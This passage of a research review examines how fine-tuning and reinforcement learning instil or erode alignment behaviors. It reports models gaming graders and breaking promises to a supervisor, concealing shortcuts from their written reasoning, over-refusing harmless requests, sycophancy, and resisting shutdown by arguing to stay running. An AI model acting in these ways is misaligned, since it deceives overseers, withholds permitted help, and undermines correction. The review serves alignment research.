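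Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account in which the variety of the model's answers matters. Let *S* be the probability that an answer will be aligned. Let *p*₍i₎ be the probability of each possible next token in answers that turn out aligned, and *q*₍j₎ the same for answers that don't. In the simplest version of their theory, fine-tuning on any data brings with it a force

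$$F_{\text{rebound}}=-S\sum_i p_i^2+(1-S)\sum_j q_j^2$$

A negative force makes the model less aligned. Suppose 90% of answers are aligned and all open with the same stock word, while the misaligned answers have ten equally likely openings. The force is −0.9 + 0.01, or −0.89. If the aligned answers also had ten equally likely openings, it would be only −0.08. The new data also adds a force, but harmless data on another subject may add very little, in which case the rebound would dominate.

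If this is right, curators who keep the style of their answers uniform, as Zhou and colleagues did for LIMA, may make the behavior easier to lose. Huang and colleagues found results consistent with this in controlled experiments on safety training. They also found that a model relearns a lost behavior faster than it first learned it, so some effect of the earlier training remains even when the behavior is gone.

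De la Fuente and Conmy tested durability on a more realistic behavior. Other researchers had fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers that reflect a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to choose murder or exfiltration (smuggling data out) in fictional scenarios. One version had only this fine-tuning, while another first had midtraining on documents about the philosophy. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on ordinary instructions, with answers the model itself had written.

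At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement on the fictional scenarios, compared with 39% for the version with midtraining. Alignment training had reduced both versions' ability on difficult science questions, and both regained ability there. A developer who checked only the science score would have thought the model was getting better. Each version had only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

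The timing of the ordinary data also mattered. Mixing it into the alignment training from the start preserved both the behavior and most of the model's ability, while adding it only afterward restored the ability but let the behavior fade. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests also choosing later training data carefully. It reports that the examples furthest from what the aligned model would have written are the most likely to cause a reversal.

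### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

Reinforcement learning supplies far more feedback than a small fine-tuning set, so it might teach a model what examples only elicit, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by RL on mathematics, code and problems with images. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts.

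An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 2% of attempts and another in 1%. With 256 attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving the first and a 92% chance of solving the second. RL then raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to 0.01%. Average success on a single attempt rises from 1.5% to 30%, but average success with 256 attempts falls from 96% to 51%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even with that many attempts.

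A base model could also reach right answers by luck with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read its reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They conclude that RL reweights solutions the base model could already produce, while training on a stronger model's worked solutions can add new ones.

RL might have this limit because a model can fail a problem too often to learn from it. Ai2's method compares eight answers to each problem, and if all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem because none beats the average. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, all eight fail in 92% of groups.

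In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) picked 20 problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then applied RL. After three such rounds, average success with 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary RL had lowered it by half a point. About 60 worked solutions, each set followed by extensive RL, apparently extended what the models could do.

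*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar division of labor between fine-tuning and RL. Fine-tuning taught its models to solve artificial problems by reasoning forward, backward or both ways. RL improved the strategies they had learned and taught models with both to choose the right one, but it never produced a strategy missing from the fine-tuning data.

Cai and colleagues cite work in which long, carefully controlled RL did expand what a model could solve, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which trained models found solutions absent from the base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports mixed results. In one small model, RL fixed 29 problems, all of which the base model could already solve within 64 attempts. Most of the early improvement came from formatting, but sustained training also produced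 a modest real gain in reasoning.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the gain from RL in individual tokens. They had the base version of Qwen3-4B write solutions to 120 competition problems, but used the RL-trained version's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of tokens.

| How the solution was written | Correct on one attempt |
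|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with the RL version's choice at about 4% of tokens | 18.4% |
| RL version alone | 19.3% |

The RL version habitually began with the word "Alright," and that word alone accounted for about a third of the gain, so it is unlikely that all of the gain was new mathematical knowledge. The 4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the RL version used the whole solution so far to choose each borrowed token, and one good choice can redirect everything after it. With 256 attempts, the mixture also solved more problems than the RL version (67.5% against 61.4%), so it kept some of the variety that RL training removes.

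Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised a small mathematics model's score from 36.0% to 73.6% on a benchmark of 500 problems by training it with RL on a single problem. Training on about 1,200 problems gave the same score. Another single problem that worked well was to calculate the speed of the wind on a sail. The base model could nearly always do everything but the last step, a cube root, and the official answer was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7), so the model is unlikely to have learned much mathematics from this problem.

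Part of the gain was again formatting. Wang and colleagues also gained 27 points without any reward, just by training the model to vary its output more. The supervision was still dense in one sense, because 1,024 answers were graded at each step, making about two million grades over 2,000 steps on one problem. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on one specially designed problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

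Short RL runs on small models seem mostly to make existing abilities more reliable, while teacher solutions or much longer training can add to those abilities. Leading developers train bigger models for far longer, so these experiments don't establish a ceiling. The experiments also measure success on problems with a known answer, whereas having one honest reply among 256 is of little use if nobody can tell which one it is.

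The limit on learning from failure also matters for alignment. A model that never volunteers that it skipped a test can't be rewarded for disclosing it, and more RL on the same tasks won't help. The model might first need a few demonstrations to get it to disclose skipped tests occasionally.

The same holds for bad behavior, since RL can strengthen a trick only after the model has stumbled on it. The model's tendencies before RL therefore matter a great deal, and Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines their effect. Suppose 30% of attempts solve a task properly, 10% exploit a flaw in the test and 60% fail. The first two earn a reward of 1 and failures earn 0, so the average reward is 0.4. In the simplest form of RL, training strengthens each behavior in proportion to its frequency times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.3 × 0.6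 = 0.18 for the proper solution and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the trick. The proper solution is strengthened more only because it was more common to begin with, so the same rewards would have favored the trick if the trick had been more common.

### Dense rewards and the grader

Millions of grades can be no better than twenty dialogues at distinguishing truth from the grader's approval. Where the grader is wrong, the grades reward the answer it approves of over the true one.

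Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured which way a real training run went. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They gave two copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the grader wants, this time about features of code, such as a compact way of writing loops. If *f* is such a feature and another party prefers its opposite, the measure is

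$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers it}-\text{rate of } f \text{ when the other party does}$$

A model that ignores both parties scores zero. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to grow during RL. It changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the company's leadership, with no grader involved, so the models were not just becoming more obedient in general.

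The test with promises made the change plainer. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives the rates at which two versions broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
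| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version was either the least honest or the most honest of the four, depending on what it believed about the grader. On a test that it recognized as a test of honesty, it would have looked more honest than its predecessor. The trend was uneven across tests, and o3 is no longer a recent model, but the experiment shows that dense rewards alone do not remove this ambiguity.

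The usual advice for a model that has learned too narrow a rule is to vary the training. This works against rules like "choose option A" or "behave well in plain chats," but it may backfire with reward seeking. Suppose a developer has compute for 10,000 training steps. If she uses them all on one kind of task, a trick specific to that task can be reinforced up to 10,000 times, and so can the strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If she spreads them evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specific trick can be reinforced at most 100 times, while the grader strategy can still be reinforced up to 10,000 times.

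*Physics of RL* works this out in a toy model, in which the rarer such reasoning is before training, the more varied the training must be for it to prevail, but enough variety can always make up for the rarity. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) likewise predicts that more varied training with the same compute favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

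Neither is a measurement of a real model. Doing what the developer intended is also a strategy that works everywhere, so variety should help it against narrow tricks too. But variety can't decide between two general strategies that earn the same reward, and wherever the grader makes mistakes, the strategy that tracks the grader earns more. Diagnostic examples would help if someone other than the grader could label them. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior may otherwise teach a reward-seeking model only what the grader currently rewards.

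Penalties can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a developer penalizes a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also covers what the model writes in its reasoning. The penalty then fits two rules, "don't take shortcuts" and "don't write about taking them." If the model mentions fewer shortcuts after training, it may have learned either rule, and the developer can no longer use its written reasoning to find out which.

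## Which alignment behaviors are latent: five cases

Since millions of grades can be as ambiguous as twenty dialogues, a developer needs some way to judge which behaviors a small set can bring out and which will take more. Four questions help, and a developer can put them to any behavior:

1. Can a prompt alone produce it in the base model?
2. Does a simpler rival rule fit the same examples?
3. Do different small sets and different random seeds (which fix chance details of training, such as the order of the examples) lead to the same generalization?
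4. Does the behavior hold in kinds of situation that the set left out?

If a prompt can produce a behavior, that behavior is at least "available" among the three grades of latency, and a small fine-tuning set may be enough to make it the default. If the behavior then fails to appear in new kinds of situations, the examples probably taught a rival rule. Agreement between training runs doesn't rule this out, because the runs can agree on the wrong rule. The narrow boxing rule, for example, showed up in an average over three seeds.

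Counting examples is a poor substitute for asking these questions. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 examples, generated to activate features missing from the starting data, to match a set of 300,000 on a test of instruction following.

### Refusing plainly harmful requests

Pretraining text includes laws, safety warnings and stories of people who refuse to take part in crimes, so a base model can plausibly tell that blowing up a house is wrong. The simpler rival rule is to refuse any request that contains alarming words. A model that has learned this rule also refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon, so refusals of harmless requests are a sign that a model has learned it.

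Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with refusals. They kept the requests the same and varied the replies, which contained only a stock refusal, only the reason for refusing, or both. They then tested the models on plainly harmful requests and on harmless ones that look similar, and repeated the experiment with more safety examples. The table shows how many of the harmless requests Llama 3.1 8B answered.

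| Safety examples | Stock refusal only | Reason only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46% | 65% | 40% |
| 512 | 32% | 71% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 67% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 18% | 66% | 34% |

In all twelve cases, the model complied with at most 6% of the plainly harmful requests on either test. So 256 examples were enough to produce the intended behavior, and eight times as many stock refusals mainly strengthened the wrong rule. The share of refusals in the training data presumably rose too, which may explain part of the decline. Reasons worked better when they named the act. With 256 examples, the model answered 75% of harmless requests when the reason began "counterfeiting money is illegal," compared with 63% when it referred only to "this kind of behavior."

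A prompt did even better than the 256 examples. Kim and Kim gave the base model a few sample exchanges, including three in which the reply to a harmful request gave a reason instead of a stock refusal. The model then answered 83% of the harmless requests and complied with 6% of the harmful ones, about the same as Meta's official chat version. The base model therefore already had the ability to refuse and much of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

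The other two questions have less encouraging answers. Models trained on small sets with identical requests generalized very differently depending on the wording of the replies. The fine-tuned Llama models also failed on an average of 20% to 25% of requests across four jailbreak-style tests.

Models may also learn the wrong rule first. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that safety tuning made two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, resist over 90% of toxic prompts but refuse over 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic. A smaller model began refusing too much early in fine-tuning.

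Diagnostic examples are the natural remedy and are easy to write here. *STAR-1* (2025) started with 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models and added up to 915 harmless requests with the same structure as the harmful ones. This reduced needless refusals, but the average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) trained models to respond normally to the harmless phrases that had come to trigger refusals. This balanced refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones much better than adding general instructions, which contain few such phrases.

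### Saying "I don't know"

People often admit ignorance in writing, so "I don't know" appears many times in a base model's training data. But each use depends on what the writer knew. A model has to say it according to the limits of its own knowledge, which no training document could have described.

The correct training answer therefore differs from model to model. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts a question as known if the original model answers it correctly and unknown if not. A developer who instead copies another model's "I don't know" answers will teach her model to decline some questions it could answer and to guess at some it can't. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes both errors in models trained to abstain.

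The simplest rival rule is to decline more often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compares models fine-tuned to abstain with the models they came from, on the same 1,000 questions. Its models can draw on supplied documents as well as their own knowledge. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly declined 89.3% of the questions it should have declined, up from 35.7%. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and the share it got right fell from 49.1% to 22.7%.

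The model's accuracy on the questions it attempted barely changed, going from 50.3% to 52.2%. In the larger 7B version, it fell from 60.5% to 57.4%. If the models had learned to withhold only their wrong answers, accuracy would have risen toward 100%. So whether they declined an answerable question had little to do with whether they would have got it right. They may have learned to decline whenever the documents fell short, even if they knew the answer.

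Admissions of ignorance also carry over poorly to new subjects. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models recognized nearly all the unanswerable questions in one data set and almost none in another, and that larger models were no better. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that training to abstain generalizes poorly across subjects and that further fine-tuning can weaken its effect.

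Reinforcement learning gives the developer more control, according to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026). Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3. The model then earns the most by answering only when its chance of being right is above 30%. If "I don't know" earns 0.6, the threshold is 60%. The developer therefore partly decides how sure a model should be before it answers, and pretraining cannot settle this.

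The models in *DeclineCraft* had already been through post-training, so their results don't show whether a prompt could produce the behavior in a base model. None of the figures in these studies comes from varying the number of training examples.

### Disagreeing with a user who is wrong

Pretraining text is full of people correcting each other, in classrooms, reviews and online arguments. It also contains a lot of polite agreement. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth.

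Anthropic has good evidence that models can already answer without sycophancy. It had Claude models search for ways to fix ten alignment failures in other models, and 98% of the methods they proposed for sycophancy trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. To get cleaner answers, Claude adjusted the model's internal activity while the model was writing them. A model that can produce the training data for a behavior, even with this help, already has most of what the behavior requires.

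In the same project, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution used just over 2,000 examples, built from simple templates or public data. Across the failures tested, this closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours to find these examples, so the search used much more feedback than the final set contains. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

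Fine-tuning can nearly eliminate sycophancy on narrow tests. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trained SmolLM, a small model, on questions with and without pressure from a user, always with the correct answer as the target. The model's rate of sycophancy on 100 test questions fell from 24% to 1%. The test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, so this result doesn't show whether the improvement extends to new situations.

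Many training sets for this behavior also fit the rule "never change your answer," which no developer wants. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) used 11,190 dialogues in which a user gives misleading feedback and the assistant reaffirms the correct answer. All of them came from one set of school science questions, whose training portion has 1,119 questions, or about one for every ten dialogues. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) likewise pairs each plain question with a version in which the user prefers a wrong option. A model that always rejected the user's suggestion would do well on those versions. These training sets lack examples in which the user objects and is right, which would distinguish the intended behavior from never changing an answer.

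Training that reduces sycophancy about facts may not reduce it about opinions either. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes accepting a user's false claim from abandoning a neutral position to endorse a user's opinion. Training sets built from exam questions leave out the second kind of sycophancy because it has no answer key.

Later training can also bring sycophancy back. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO passed sycophancy from teacher models to a student through preference data that was not about sycophancy. As with admitting ignorance, none of these results shows how sycophancy changes with the number of examples.

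### A thousand honesty examples

Admitting ignorance and contradicting a mistaken user are both parts of honesty, so a developer might train them together. Suppose she collects 1,000 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and doesn't always know which is which. An ordinary grader prefers the true answer for 940 questions. Those choices fit both "tell the truth" and "say what the grader will approve." For the other 60, which involve popular misconceptions and hidden faults in code, the grader prefers the false answer.

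If the grader picks the training answers, the set has 60 examples that favor approval and none that favor truth. So the developer asks experts to check all 1,000 examples. They correct 50 of the grader's mistakes but make the other ten themselves. The set now has 50 diagnostic examples for truth, or 5%, and ten that still favor approval. In the experiment with trading crews, 2% diagnostic examples was enough to change what the larger models did, so 5% might be enough here. But the charter in that experiment was much easier to apply than "tell the truth" is, and its diagnostic examples contained no errors.

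No example in the set favors truth over the rival rule "say what experts will approve," and the ten shared mistakes favor the rival rule.

The developer can still test what the model learned by having it report on its own work, a situation her training questions left out. She could give it 400 programming tasks, each with one required test that fails to run, and have it write a report after each task. In half of the tasks, she would tell the model that the reviewer will see the full log, and in the other half, that the reviewer will see only the report. She would keep the log in both cases.

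An honest model would mention the missing test equally often in both halves, while a model that seeks approval would mention it mainly when the reviewer has the log. Suppose the model mentions it in 180 of 200 reports with the log and 120 of 200 without. The gap is 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 4, so it is very unlikely to be chance. If the rate with the log were still 90%, a ten-point gap would also be unlikely to be chance, but a five-point gap could easily be. The overall rate matters too, since a model that mentioned the test in 40% of reports in both halves would have no gap but still be unreliable.

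She should run the same test on copies trained without the 50 diagnostic examples, using several random seeds for each version. If the gap is consistently smaller in the copies trained with the examples, the examples helped. She would also have to check for side effects on other values, since Liu and colleagues found such effects hard to predict from descriptions.

A large gap is strong evidence of approval seeking, but the absence of a gap is weaker evidence of honesty. A model may show no gap because it suspects, perhaps correctly, that somebody keeps the log anyway. Training it to believe that nobody does, the way Højmark and colleagues changed o3's beliefs about its grader, would make the test more convincing.

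### Following a developer's own policy

Pretraining can't teach a model an arbitrary rule such as the 230-euro limit on refunds, but it can teach the model to follow a rule that someone states. Baines and colleagues tested a model that had been trained on documents about the trading charter. Reminding it of the charter by name hardly changed its choices, but it followed the charter more often when they listed the rules in the prompt.

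Models learn the parts of a policy that their fine-tuning examples show. The charter has seven clauses that can decide which crew gets a voyage. In one experiment, all 8,192 fine-tuning examples followed the charter, but only five of the clauses ever decided the outcome. The models learned those five almost perfectly. On voyages that depended on the other two, one of which limits how many voyages a crew may make in a week, GLM-4.5-Air chose the right crew 19% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 26%, compared with 20% for picking at random among five crews.

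The rival rule is the same policy with some clauses missing. It is simpler and fits every example. Midtraining on documents that explained all seven clauses raised the figures to 53% and 37%. The improvement was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples.

In a second experiment, fine-tuning models on some rules of an invented programming language made them worse at following the others. Baines and colleagues created the language, "Python 4," and midtrained models on documents about eight of its rules. They then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 1,024 chat examples, most of them programs that used only four of the rules. The models got better at those four, such as ending each line with two semicolons, but at every model size they got worse at the other four, such as writing AND in capitals. The researchers had removed all programs that needed those other four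 rules, and a learner could mistake their absence for evidence against the rules.

Small fine-tuning sets work much better when the prompt states the policy and the model only has to learn to apply it. *RAISE* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to turn an organization's written requirements into formal access rules, such as who may approve a document. The model solved 20 of 256 test cases before training on the organization's own data and 243 after training on 1,024 examples, even though every test case combined rules in a way that did not appear in the training set. The model knew the parts and only had to combine them, as with "a beautiful five days."

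*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) tested a harder kind of transfer, to an entirely new procedure for telephone agents that collect debts. Training raised the number of calls for which a 9-billion-parameter model recorded the right outcome from 11 to 18 out of 21. A larger model could follow procedures to some extent without this training. The study did not test whether a model can switch to a revised version of a procedure it has already learned, as it would need to when a shop shortens its return period.

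One sentence stating a policy can do more than examples to make a model apply it everywhere. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model on answers that each stated the boxing policy, but did not train it to write the boxed answers themselves. The model still boxed 97.4% of its answers outside mathematics.

### Accepting correction and shutdown

Pretraining text could teach a model either to accept shutdown or to resist it. The text describes people routinely switching off machines and handing over their work when they leave a job, but also many characters who try to stay alive. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that self-preservation in today's models is most likely a pattern learned from such characters. That is plausible, but the paper offers it as an interpretation of other people's experiments and doesn't test it.

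Reinforcement learning is another possible source. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that researchers at Palisade, which studies dangerous AI behavior, suggest models may resist shutdown partly because training on mathematics and code rewards them for finishing tasks. The rival rule would then be "finish the task," which fits every training example in which nobody interrupts. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which unfinished tasks led some leading models to resist shutdown. A second rival rule, "accept shutdown when someone is checking," would fit even the examples in which somebody does interrupt.

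A prompt can get some models to accept shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gave three models programming tasks in which they could avoid shutdown to exploit the tests. They stopped trying to avoid it when told that their goal was an update-accepting version of passing the tests. These models had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't establish that the behavior is available in a base model.

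Most of the evidence on small sets concerns the opposite behavior. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on single replies that gave reasons for keeping the model running, such as the context it had built up. They tested it in 36 interactive scenarios of up to eight turns. In one, the model worked at a university help desk during a change of systems. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university leave it available. The more explicit the reasons in the training replies, the stronger the behavior was in the new scenarios.

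The training data doesn't have to mention shutdown so openly. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find 6,575 sets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that induce one of eight unwanted behaviors, including resistance to shutdown. In 63% of trials on a sample of 64 sets, machine learning researchers picked a behavior that the set induced, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model did so in 86%. The standard for inclusion was fairly low, since a set only had to raise the behavior clearly above its usual rate in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but many sets also worked on larger models and other model families.

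These results show that a small fine-tuning set can weaken a model's acceptance of shutdown, and perhaps another could strengthen it just as easily. But they don't show how many examples that would take, or whether the acceptance would last when the model had a strong reason to continue. Using a larger model may not help, since *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models were less willing to accept changes to their own values, though it measured stated preferences in models that are now old.

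### The five behaviors compared

The confidence ratings in the table reflect how directly the experiments bear on each verdict. They are lower where the studies started from already post-trained models or tested only familiar kinds of situations.

| Behavior | Latent grade | Rival rule | Evidence for small sets | Need for dense supervision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing plainly harmful requests | Available | Refuse whatever sounds dangerous | Strong: 256 examples make it the default | Low for plain requests, higher for harmless look-alikes and jailbreaks | High |
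| Saying "I don't know" | Probably represented, only partly available | Decline more often | Weak: large loss of right answers | High, with labels based on the model's own knowledge | Medium |
| Disagreeing with a user who is wrong | Available | Never change your answer | Good on factual questions, little on opinions | Moderate, including users who are right | Medium |
| Following a developer's own policy | Following a stated rule is available; the policy itself is not latent | The same policy without the clauses not shown | Strong for clauses shown, weak for the rest | High, unless the prompt states the policy | High |
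| Accepting correction or shutdown | Available in some post-trained models; unknown in base models | Finish the task, or accept only when someone is checking | Mostly shows small sets weakening it | Probably high, and may not exclude the second rival | Low |
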